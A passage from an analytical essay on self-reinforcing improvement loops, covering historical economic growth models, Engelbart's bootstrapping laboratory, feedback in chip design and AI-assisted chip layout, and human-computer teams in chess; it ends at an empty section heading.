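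These odds are meaningful only if the equation is right, and Roodman's own checks found periods when it predicted output poorly. When he fitted it to the data before 1820 and projected forward, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulated histories. Output was also higher than expected in 1870 and 1913, and has been lower than expected since 1990. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he takes the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and might either take off again or collapse.

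The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, had proposed a different pattern. He divided the past two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own exponential growth and each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. In this model, growth can speed up without any loop having a strength above one. For example, a large farming economy might double every thousand years while a tiny industrial one inside it doubles every fifteen. At first the total grows at the farming rate, but it grows faster as industry's share rises, until it settles at the industrial rate. An observer who saw only the total might mistake this change for a runaway.

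Hanson suggested that if another growth era arrived and the pattern of earlier eras held, the economy might double in days. That forecast rests on very few transitions between eras, and he called the evidence for it weak.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that the data can show whether growth accelerated over a long period or jumped once around the industrial revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates fit a long acceleration no better than a single jump. Hanson's curves aren't an independent check, because Hanson (2000) used many of the same population estimates as Kremer.

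The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that an error of 50 per cent in the population for the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration between ancient and medieval times, and that the real error might well be larger. But he still thought a single accelerating curve was a simpler explanation than separate exponentials and fitted the more reliable data since 1500 better. Roodman, also replying to Garfinkel, granted that the accelerations might have come in episodes and might all be over. But he objected to testing only whether growth had been proportional to output, as in Kremer's simple model, since any B above zero is enough for a runaway.

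Garfinkel's objection mainly weakens the claim that one loop accelerated steadily for ten thousand years. It weakens the comparison of isolated regions less, because that comparison depends on how the regions ranked in 1500, not on guesses about the population in 5000 BC. The evidence that larger populations invented more is therefore stronger than the evidence for any curve fitted to all of history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has used the long acceleration in arguments about AI, calls the past only a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit".

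### Could AI replace the missing people?

If the loop broke because output stopped producing more inventors, machines that invent might restore it. A reader commenting on *1960* reasoned that AI systems can copy themselves, so population size would no longer limit growth. Companies could spend their profits on chips, run more artificial researchers on them, and earn more from what those researchers discovered. Generations would also be much shorter, because copying a program is far faster than raising a child. Roodman likewise considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

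This argument concerns automation. A tool that makes researchers faster but still needs them doesn't increase their number, and Kremer's work suggests that this matters a great deal. In a more general version of his model, taken from Charles Jones, the yearly addition to technology depends separately on the number of people and on the technology they already have. The effect of existing technology is the loop strength when population stays constant. Kremer argues that it can't be above one, because growth in income per person would then have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, as it had in the nineteenth, and it did not.

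With some assumptions about recent growth, he estimates this strength at 0.4. The estimated effect of population is 1.2, so 1 per cent more people add 1.2 per cent to the pace of invention. In the old loop, 1 per cent better technology also brought 3 per cent more people, which added another 3.6 per cent to the pace. The total loop strength, measured in technology instead of people, was therefore 4, but it drops to 0.4 without the extra people.

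On these figures, a tool that permanently doubled every researcher's output would double the growth of technology at first. As further progress became harder, growth would slow until it was no faster than it would have been without the tool, leaving technology about 3.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. AI could also bring in people who could not have done research before, but their number is limited too.

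This reply is weak because it treats the tool as a single improvement, whereas AI tools keep getting better. If each 1 per cent of progress also made researchers more than 0.6 per cent more productive, beyond the help they have always had from better instruments, the total would pass one without more researchers. Researchers have used formal models of AI research to examine whether that is likely. Kremer's estimate describes technology as a whole, and AI research may behave differently, but the estimate does cover a period in which researchers gained the telephone, the photocopier and the computer.

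## Engelbart's laboratory, 1962 to 1977

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted the staff of his laboratory to invent their own tools for intellectual work, whereas most of the researchers behind Kremer's figures got their telephones and computers from other people. From 1963 until 1977, the staff deliberately ran an augmentation loop on themselves.

### A person and four kinds of help

Engelbart had serviced radar screens as a technician in the US Navy. In 1951 he pictured himself working at a large screen like those, connected to a computer that he shared with colleagues at other screens. He joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, in 1957, and a small grant from the Air Force gave him time to work out the idea.

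Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that nobody tackles a complex problem with the bare brain. People rely on four kinds of help, which he called augmentation means:

1. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers.
2. Language covers the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols that stand for them.
3. Methodology is the set of procedures and strategies by which a person organises the work.
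4. Training is the practice that makes someone good at using the other three.

Engelbart wanted to improve the whole combination, because a change in one part makes new changes possible in the others. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like scanner attached. When the writer passes the scanner over old text, the machine types it again. At first this only saves typing, but a writer who can quickly build a new draft from pieces of old ones can also put thoughts down in any order and sort them out later. That makes it practical to follow more complicated lines of thought and to keep files that would once have been too much trouble, and the files in turn allow more elaborate ways of working. Engelbart expected most of the benefit to come from these later changes rather than from the time saved typing.

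He also thought that a person's effectiveness at intellectual work had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". If he was right, better tools and methods could make people much more effective without any change to their brains. He saw no reason why the gains should not be comparable to those in travel since the days of the horse and the sailing boat.

### Bootstrapping

Engelbart gave nine reasons for starting with computer programmers, including that they can solve realistic problems alone and that it is easy to check whether a program works. The last was that the research itself would require a lot of programming, so anything that helped programmers would speed it up. The researchers would be making "better tools for a class to which they themselves belong". He called this positive feedback the regenerative feature of the plan, and the strategy became known as bootstrapping.

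Engelbart proposed to give four to six people freedom to work and tell them to get good at whatever programming their own research needed. They should first build quick, rough tools to help them make the harder ones. He wrote that such work could "probably spiral upwards indefinitely", but he wanted to divide it once it had proved the idea. One group would keep improving the researchers' own tools, and another would turn the results into systems for outside users.

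Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records, but the prospect of feedback changed his mind. He now wanted only enough method to tell when an improvement had happened and which of two inventions was more valuable. He argued that if the tools worked, the researchers would notice without refined measurements that they were writing and repairing programs faster. If no gain was obvious after a year or so, it would be time for more scientific methods.

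The one striking number in the 1962 report comes from an invented character called Joe, who is showing a visitor around an invented laboratory. Joe says that three people working together with the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it.

### What the team built

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began funding the work in early 1963, through J. C. R. Licklider, who had written about the partnership of people and computers. *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, Engelbart's memoir from the mid-1980s, suggests that the first year was largely wasted. Licklider wanted the team to use a distant computer in Santa Monica over a data link. The small computer at the team's end cost more than $100,000 and had about 12 kilobytes of memory. Support from NASA, the American space agency, then saved the programme and helped to pay for better equipment.

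From 1964 the team tested ways of pointing at things on a screen. They timed several devices, took error correction into account, and found that a small wooden box on wheels, the first mouse, performed best. They also tried a device controlled by the knee and one that followed the nose. For some months people could use whichever device they liked, and everyone chose the mouse. With the other hand, the user typed letters on a five-key keyset by pressing combinations of keys, like chords on a piano.

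By 1968 Engelbart had a workstation in his office, and his staff shared six to ten more. Their software, NLS (for "online system"), kept text in a branching outline. A user could fold the outline to show only the headings, follow a link from one passage to another, or work on a document with someone at a different screen. The staff wrote their programs and reports in NLS, and later their budgets and purchase orders.

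The team built some tools only to make other tools. One was a program that generated compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. They used it to create special programming languages, and wrote parts of NLS in those. Around 1970 they had to move NLS to a new type of computer. They wrote the new version on the old machine, using NLS, and sent it to a computer in Utah for testing over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Engelbart recalled that the move took "remarkably short time", and gave part of the credit to the network and part to NLS. This is about the best evidence that the loop worked, but he didn't say how long the move took or compare it with another project.

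On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system at a conference in San Francisco. For ninety minutes he worked at a console on the stage while a projector showed the audience his screen, enlarged to twenty feet wide. Colleagues in Menlo Park, thirty miles away, appeared in a window and took control of the cursor. The public had never seen a mouse before. The team thought everyone would now start augmenting, but Engelbart said "it didn't happen".

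### How the laboratory came apart

In 1967 Engelbart volunteered his laboratory as the information centre for the ARPANET. The network's users were mostly computer specialists, so he hoped they would be the next group to take up NLS and help improve it. But according to Bardini and Friedewald's *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002), many of them wanted at most a library of technical documents. They had simpler programs for electronic mail, and the NLS mail system never spread beyond the laboratory.

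Serving outsiders also interfered with the team's own tools. In October 1973 Richard Watson, one of the managers, wrote that it was hard to keep to a plan when research and a public service ran on the same system, because each kept changing what the other needed. By then the staff had given up the fast display system they had built for themselves, because Engelbart wanted them to use the same slower, remote service as their clients. They also lost their built-in graphics for a time, so the loop had left them with worse tools than they started with.

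In 1970 and 1971 several of NLS's creators left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center. The next year Engelbart tried to improve the human side of the system by dividing the staff into four groups, each of which had to meet for at least two hours a week to discuss themselves and the organisation. Staff members complained of vague goals and of surprises from Engelbart, and several felt that the laboratory was becoming a service and doing less and less research. Some took courses run by est, a self-improvement movement, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Watson, meanwhile, had found at a meeting of network engineers that they regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke".

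NASA's support had ended by 1969. ARPA and the Air Force kept funding the laboratory until 1977, but from 1974 a growing share of their money was for applications that other organisations had specified. Engelbart says his own line of research then virtually stopped. The staff still grew, by his count from about 18 in 1969 to about 45 in 1976, though Bardini and Friedewald put the 1969 figure at about 30.

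In 1977 SRI sold the system to Tymshare, which rented out computer time. Tymshare renamed it Augment and marketed it for office automation, and Engelbart moved there with a small part of his team. Customers did not want what he had been trying to build. He wrote that the system survived in "a funny, dumb way", often like a bulldozer helping people in their back yards.

### Nobody measured the loop

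There is no known measurement of the team's own productivity. The laboratory's careful tests covered parts of the system, measuring, for example, which pointing device was quickest or how fast people learned the keyset. Bair (1974), in *Evaluation and Analysis of an Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, observed that ten years of effort had been to develop the system, "not to directly consider its effects".

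Bair studied people at an Air Force research centre in Rome, New York, seven months after they began using NLS on an experimental basis. He gave them questionnaires and a proficiency test, interviewed them, and recorded who communicated with whom. He was studying what NLS did for its customers, so his results had no bearing on whether its makers were building the next version any faster.

To measure the loop, someone would have had to give similar jobs to programmers of equal skill, some using the NLS of, say, 1968 and others using the NLS of 1971, and compare their times. Engelbart's 1962 plan called for knowing when an improvement had happened, but it left that judgement to researchers who were enthusiastic about the tools. They were also learning to use the tools while building them, so some of any improvement would have come from practice.

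### UberTool

Engelbart's laboratory came up again in 2008, when Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated runaway self-improvement on a blog. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that help improve one another. Its staff improve the tools, use the better versions to improve them again, and repeat this rapidly until the company can more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what would convince anyone that such a plan was reasonable.

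Hanson then named Engelbart as the person he knew of who had come closest to trying it. He acknowledged that Engelbart never aimed to take over the world. But Engelbart had seen very early that computer tools could improve one another unusually well, knew in some detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for many years. These conditions were very favorable for a small group to race ahead, but his team didn't. Anyone who now expects a small project to do so with self-improving AI could consider what odds they would have given Engelbart in 1962.

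Yudkowsky answered that the loop in Menlo Park was weak from the start, for two reasons.

The first is that most of the work of thinking happens out of sight. A text editor helps with the visible part, such as moving paragraphs, but not with having ideas. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is handling the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. Also, only gains in the ability to make better tools feed the self-improvement loop. A compiler that programmers run on its own code may come out 50 per cent faster, but it is no better at finding further improvements, so the gain comes once. Engelbart's tools gave some benefit every year, but never enough to produce many further improvements.

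Yudkowsky's second reason was the size of the team. If a group produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, making the group 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only half a per cent. Nobody would notice a gain that small, since companies and universities routinely tolerate obstacles that reduce their scientists' productivity by more than 10 per cent. He also imagined a first gain of 50 per cent that leads to a second of 10 per cent and a third of 1 per cent. Together these make the team about 67 per cent more productive, which is not enough to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains.

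Yudkowsky's conclusion bears on whether runaway self-improvement can begin while people still do part of the work. He argued that no small group can pull far ahead as long as the intellectual work now done by the rest of the world has to pass through thousands or millions of engineers. He thought this would be different if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of that work.

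Some readers of the debate thought the loop had obviously worked and that both men had missed this. They argued that computers were a set of tools that improved one another and had taken over the world within a few decades, though most of the inventions came from people other than Engelbart. One reader asked how anyone could place two billion transistors on the next processor without using current processors. Yudkowsky agreed that the mouse had conquered the world, but as part of a broad, slow cascade that merged into ordinary economic growth.

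This third reading has considerable merit, but it doesn't establish a runaway. One person who favoured it also pointed out that a computer mouse left in a room overnight would not produce Windows XP by morning. That software took tens of thousands of hours of skilled labour, a great deal of money and advanced factories. The computer industry kept adding labour, money and factories, so its growth alone cannot show that the feedback was strong.

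### What one failure can show

The case is better evidence against some loops than against others. Suppose that the effectiveness of Engelbart's staff was 1 in 1964, when the experiments began, and that it grew at first by either 5 or 20 per cent a year. With the outside inputs held fixed, the three loop strengths used earlier would have given these levels twelve years later:

| Loop strength | Initial growth of 5% a year | Initial growth of 20% a year |
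|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | infinite after 10 years |

Anyone would have noticed the two lower results on the right. With a strength of one, the 45 people of 1976 would have been doing the work of about 500, so the laboratory's history is strong evidence against a loop that starts fast and keeps its pace. But the three results on the left are so close together that only careful measurement could have distinguished them, and over the same period the staff more than doubled and some of the best people left. With a strength of 1.5 and a start of 5 per cent, the runaway would have taken forty years, but the laboratory lasted only fourteen.

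Weak feedback is still the most natural explanation for what happened inside the laboratory. Engelbart had said that success would be obvious, but after nearly a decade it was not obvious to the engineers who dealt with his laboratory, and they joked about the place. But they were judging its service and may have known little about how fast its programmers worked. Yudkowsky's explanation for why the feedback was weak is also conjecture. He made up the factor of ten and admitted he was reading heavily between the lines of a single report. Engelbart had placed his hopes in the changes in working methods that would follow from easier editing, and nobody has measured those either.

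The claim that the team was too small is much easier to support. The team bought its computers from other companies, and in the 1970s it built Intel's first microprocessor into a device that let ordinary terminals run NLS. Engelbart had counted on such help from the beginning. He chose to work with screens when they were extremely expensive because he expected prices to fall by the time his team learned to use them. A larger laboratory could have written more of its own software, but it would still have waited for other companies' chips. More staff did not keep the research going after 1974, when the sponsors wanted other things.

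Critics often say that the tools were too hard to learn. The keyset never caught on, and the staff themselves took a year or more to get used to the Journal, a permanent archive of their messages and documents. One person never managed to put a memo into it. Engelbart defended the design. His children had mastered the keyset in less than a week at the age of six, and he compared easy software to a tricycle, which nobody has to learn to balance but which doesn't go very far. The system was also expensive, and a terminal that could show the later graphics cost $10,000 to $15,000. These barriers help explain why outsiders stayed away, which deprived the laboratory of the money and fresh ideas that more users might have brought. But they can't explain a weak improvement loop among the staff, who had learned the system and used it every day.

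The remaining possibility is that the gains were real but went to everyone. The people who left for Xerox used the ideas they had worked out in Menlo Park to build a personal workstation. Bob Belleville, who had developed graphics for NLS, worked on the hardware of Xerox's Star computer and then managed the Macintosh project at Apple. Spillovers like these would keep any laboratory from getting ahead of everyone else, however well its tools worked, so Hanson's example is stronger evidence against a takeover by one small team than against self-sustaining acceleration across an industry. But the industry's feedback loop was slow. Engelbart's staff were using the mouse by the mid-1960s, and it reached a mass market only with the Macintosh in 1984.

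## Computers that design computers

Engelbart's staff could write their own software, but they had to wait for other companies to make better chips. Those companies' engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one, so faster chips help them design the next generation faster. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence made of people and computers. Faster chips let Intel run more sophisticated simulations, and its design software could do more of the work for the hundreds of people working on each chip. Naam argued that this feedback loop had been running for years without causing runaway self-improvement.

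### Why nobody draws a chip by hand

Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, by hand. It had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that carry out a chip's logic. By 2013, as Yudkowsky noted, Intel's largest Core i7 processor had over two billion, and people could no longer design one without computers. Someone who drew one transistor a second without stopping would need 63 years to draw two billion.

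Computers now do much of the work at every stage of a design:

1. Engineers write a description of what the chip should do at each tick of its clock, in a language much like a programming language.
2. A simulator runs test programs on this description, so that engineers can find mistakes before the chip exists.
3. A synthesis program turns the description into a list of simple logic circuits and the connections between them.
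4. Placement and routing programs decide where each circuit goes and where the wires run.
5. Other programs calculate whether every signal will arrive in time, how much power the chip will use, and whether the factory can make it. If something fails, the engineers go back to an earlier stage.

The finished layout then goes to the factory, a step called tapeout.

Checking is the clearest example of why chip design takes so much computing power. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. Engineers therefore simulate a selection of cases and prove mathematically that some parts are correct. Finding the best layout is also too hard, so programs search for a good one. In both tasks, a faster computer can try more possibilities in the same time.

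Much of this automation is old. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov recalls that people once thought routing wires was a distinctly human skill, but the algorithms for it later became undergraduate coursework. Synthesis once seemed too abstract for a machine. As programs took over these tasks, engineers concentrated on deciding what the chip should do, so the process as a whole still augmented engineers even though some stages were fully automatic.

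### Eighteen times the researchers

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Since the 1970s the interval has been about two years, and the pattern is known as Moore's law. At that rate, the number of transistors on a chip doubles twenty times in 40 years, from 2,300 in 1971 to 2.4 billion in 2011.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much research it took to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. It divides the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment by the wages of highly educated workers to get a number of "effective researchers". Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while the doubling continued at about the same rate. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate thus fell by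 a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year.

The loop strength follows from these figures. Bloom and colleagues use a formula in which

growth rate = constant × researchers × density^(−β),

where density is the number of transistors on a chip and β measures how quickly returns diminish. Over the 43 years, density rose about three million times. Three million to the power 0.2 is about 20, close to the 18-fold fall in each researcher's contribution, so β is about 0.2. The pace of improvement, meaning the density added each year, is the growth rate times the density. With a fixed number of researchers it is proportional to density^0.8, which makes the loop strength 0.8. This already includes the help that engineers got from better computers, because their computers were improving the whole time.

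The formula implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have become about a thousand times denser by 2014 instead of three million times, and each further doubling would have taken about eight years. Keeping up the old rate without more researchers would have required each doubling to make the existing ones about 15 per cent more productive, on top of the help they actually got.

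The result depends on whose research counts:

| Research included | Growth in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.81 |
| Each firm's research in proportion to its semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 0.86 |
| A broader count, with less weight for conglomerates | 26-fold | 0.78 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 0.61 |

The last row is misleading because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971 and then grew enormously. The other estimates are all below one, though those for chips are closer to one than those for most of the technologies in the study. For corn yields, β was between 4.5 and 7.2, high enough that with a fixed research effort even the number of bushels added each year would have shrunk.

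Money was a second link in the loop, because sales of better chips paid for more research. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for computing grew so fast that research was still worth funding even as it became less productive. If better chips had earned all the extra research money, this link would have supplied the missing 0.2 and brought the total to exactly one, enough for steady exponential growth but not for acceleration. But some of the buyers' money came from growth elsewhere in the economy, so the true total was probably lower. The regularity of the doubling is not good evidence for a total of one either, because the industry treated the doubling as a target. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to stay on schedule.

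Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging researchers. A doubling today adds millions of times as many transistors as one did in the early 1970s, so it unsurprisingly takes more people. In absolute terms, each researcher now adds roughly 165,000 times as much density a year as in 1971. This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it does not change the loop strength. A runaway requires the growth rate to rise by itself, and the chip industry needed 18 times the effort to keep its growth rate level.

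A more serious doubt is what to count as research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that such estimates can miss better equipment and discoveries in neighbouring fields, and that a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one. They add that often no measure of research effort fits the record of progress significantly better than a model that ignores effort. The figure of 0.8 is therefore rough. But overlooking help from other fields would not hide runaway improvement. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help makes researchers look more productive than they are, so the decline would have been even steeper without it.

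### Intel with ten-year-old computers

We can't tell from a total of 0.8 how much of the feedback came through the engineers' computers. Yudkowsky raised that question in 2008, around the time of his debate with Hanson about Engelbart. He asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers could use only the kind of computers available in 1998, and how much it would speed up if they were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the faster machines but learn nothing from the design.

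He guessed that not much would happen in either case. Chips might double every 19 or 17 months instead of every 18. He didn't think computing power limited Intel, because the company probably spent little on it compared with salaries and factories. If it had only old machines, it could link many of them together. He said he didn't work at Intel and would accept correction from anyone who did.

A reader who said he had worked there, including two years in manufacturing process development, disagreed. He thought more computing power led to faster progress, probably roughly in proportion. Circuits behave differently as they shrink, so engineers had to simulate an old design again before printing it at a smaller size. Linking many slow machines could not replace a fast one, because few people could write software that divided such work efficiently.

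Yudkowsky asked him for a rough estimate. He thought that chip design speed would scale closely with computing power, so computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and developing a new process requires many physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up. He had never designed such processes himself and cautiously assumed that faster computers would have no effect on their development.

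The two men's opinions on Moore's law in the strict sense are therefore closer than they first appear, though neither man had measurements. They differ on design, where the former employee's experience should count for more.

Their exchange also suggests that slower computers would delay chip development more than faster ones would speed it up. In a hypothetical schedule, a new generation of chips takes 12 months of physical experiments followed by 12 months of computing. With computers 100 times as fast, the computing takes less than four days, but the whole process still takes about a year. With computers 100 times as slow, the computing takes a century. Engineers wouldn't wait that long. The former employee expected them to choose much more conservative designs and bring out new ones more slowly.

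He also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. Engineers used the extra speed of each new computer to simulate a more complicated successor. The loop could therefore be essential but weak, because engineers needed each chip to design the next one but did not finish any sooner.

Another reader noticed a possible test. Around 2004 processors stopped getting much faster at running a single sequence of instructions, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip. If Intel depended on this speed, Moore's law should have faltered, but in 2013 Yudkowsky reported that transistor density was still on track. Either the speed had mattered less than the former employee thought, or engineers had learned to divide their simulations among many processors, as he had thought they could for familiar kinds of design.

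To show what strong feedback would look like, Yudkowsky imagined that the researchers were programs running on the chips. After 18 months, both the chips and the researchers would be twice as fast. The next doubling would then take nine months, and the one after that four and a half. Computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. He called the scenario completely unrealistic, but the arithmetic also works with diminishing returns. If the researchers' speed rises in proportion to the density of the chips, that link adds 1 to the 0.8 and brings the total to 1.8. The link is missing for human engineers, who do not think any faster when chips improve. Yudkowsky also had to assume that robots and sensors would speed up along with the researchers, since otherwise physical experiments would take as long as before.

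### The compiler that improves itself once

A simpler case is the compiler that runs on its own code, which Yudkowsky used as an example in the debate about Engelbart. An optimising compiler looks for faster instructions that do the same job. Suppose that a programmer writes the code for a better one:

1. The old compiler translates the new code. The result knows the better optimising rules but runs slowly, because the old compiler produced its instructions.
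2. This slow version translates the new code again. The result has the same rules and runs faster.
3. The fast version translates the code once more. It applies the same rules as the slow version, only sooner, so it produces exactly the same instructions, and nothing improves.

Developers use the last translation as a test, because any difference between the final two versions points to a mistake. The loop strength is zero because a programmer has to think of a new rule to get any further gain. Yudkowsky compared this to buying a bond and spending the interest every year, which raises the owner's income slightly once but doesn't make it keep growing.

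Chip-design software benefits a little from running on a faster computer, because it can try more layouts and may find a better one. But its search method stays the same until someone improves it.

### Google's layouts

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google program that uses machine learning to improve at arranging the parts of a chip. It learns by trial and error, and practising on some chips makes it better at new ones. The program divides the chip into a grid and places the large blocks, such as memory, one at a time. An older method then arranges the small circuits around them. The program's score depends on the length of the wires and on how crowded the parts and connections are, and it learns to choose positions that score better.

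In 2021 the Google team claimed in the journal *Nature* that the program took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human designers on all key measures. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that Google renamed the program AlphaChip and said in 2024 that it had used it for three generations of its own AI chips, called TPUs. The loop therefore appears to be complete, since AI is helping to lay out the chips that run AI.

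Other researchers dispute that the program beats older methods. In 2022 a different group at Google reported better results from simulated annealing, a 1980s technique in which a computer makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it does not get stuck. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, also found that annealing did better. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply by Google authors, objected that the critics had not first trained the program on other chips, had given it too little computing power, might have stopped training too soon, and had used test chips based on older manufacturing technology.

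Cheng and colleagues then repeated and extended their tests to answer these objections. They used the pre-trained program that Google had released in August 2024, doubled the suggested length of training, ran about ten times as many data-collection jobs as before and added test chips in newer technology. Annealing and human experts still did better than Google's program and needed far less computing power. The critics add that, as of November 2025, Google had still not released all the data and code behind the *Nature* paper, so nobody outside the company can repeat the original work.

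The critics have the better evidence on the public test chips. Their experiments cannot show how much the program helped with Google's TPUs, and the critics deliberately left out a later option that combines the program with another placement method. But even if Google were clearly right, the program would improve only one stage of chip design, and Markov says ordinary algorithms already routinely beat human designers at that stage.

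### Engineers and agents

Language models have since come into use in the earlier stages, where people write and check the description of the chip. At the University of California, Berkeley, Borivoje Nikolić and Sagar Karandikar built a system on top of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's tool for evolving programs, and used it to improve the rules that determine what a processor keeps in its small, fast memory. Tom's Hardware reports that the system took two days to find rules that beat the previous best by 5.3 per cent on one set of Google workloads, and 18 days to gain another 0.9 per cent on an older test that researchers had already worked on extensively. Karandikar called the results a first sign of life, but said that people still had to come up with ideas and guide the model.

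Markov finds some of the biggest gains in more routine work, such as turning an engineer's verbal description of a chip's power supply into a formal one. The saving is modest: a job that took a couple of days now takes a couple of hours, and someone still has to check the result. He is most optimistic about AI that manages the whole design process, for instance by judging whether a run will fail or everything has to start again. He also warns that a model cannot design the "best" chip until someone has specified exactly what "best" means.

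Engineers have also tried using agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to design whole processors. Mohammed (2025), in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, produced two simple processors this way, with an engineer guiding the agent, especially during debugging and synthesis. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote, tested and improved a processor design and ran it on a reprogrammable chip. A person set the goals, suggested the main design changes, approved the work and decided when to stop.

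*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an agent built by the start-up Verkor took 12 hours to turn a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor layout without human help. It puts the processor's performance at about that of a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, points out that Verkor had tested the processor only in simulation and had not manufactured it. Elektroniktidningen's *En AI har designat en Riscfemma* adds that the agent sometimes treated the hardware description like an ordinary program, whose lines run one after another, and did not try to optimise the design unless told to. A design for real production would have needed more work by people.

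Larger companies report gains on real products, but outsiders have not checked most of these figures. OpenAI says that AI helped it take its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tapeout in nine months. According to Tom's Hardware, the company reported that AI improved one multiplier circuit by 56 per cent over the human version, but reduced the area of two larger computing units by only 8 and 10 per cent. OpenAI has not said that AI invented the chip's overall architecture. According to Dir.bg's *Китай вкара ИИ агенти в проектирането на чипове*, the Chinese design-software firm Empyrean claims that agents have cut one optimisation and simulation step from four weeks to one. Saving three weeks would shorten a nine-month project like OpenAI's by about 8 per cent.

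Such savings could still matter if they kept growing. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, if a fixed research workforce became more than about 15 per cent more productive with each doubling of chip density, progress would keep accelerating on its own, even with people still doing much of the work. But the 15 per cent would have to apply to all the research behind denser chips, and the gains reported so far are almost all in design. Engineers developing a new manufacturing process still have to make test chips, measure them and try again.

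## People and programs in chess and Go

What people add to a program is easier to measure in chess than in chip design, where engineers who guide an agent rarely learn how it would have done without them. In chess, a person, a program and a team of both can all play one another. The results give some idea of how long people remain useful to a machine that keeps improving. Go provides an example of a self-improvement loop with no people in it, which the earlier cases lack.

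### Two amateurs with three computers

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match of "advanced chess", in which each could consult a computer during the games. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov describes the aim as "the highest level of chess ever played". He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier, but the match in León ended 3–3. According to Kasparov, the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

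In June 2005, a "freestyle" tournament on the Playchess server let people and machines enter in any combination. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, were eliminated early. When four entrants remained, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

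Four days later the site announced that two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had won. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. The two used three computers and beat teams that included strong grandmasters. Stephen had a master's degree in statistics and worked with databases, according to *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, the winners' own account. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method for working with their machines could beat a strong player with a worse method.

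One tournament could be a fluke, but a later study found something similar. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary tournaments, tournaments for engines (chess programs) and tournaments for "centaurs" (teams of a human and a machine). Skill at playing with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill.

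Engines on their own were already close behind. In 2007 a 32-processor machine came first among 112 entrants in a qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It finished only sixth in the final. A team led by Vasik Rajlich won, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Rajlich had written Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time, so he at least could use what he learned from such games to write a better program.

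### When people stopped adding strength

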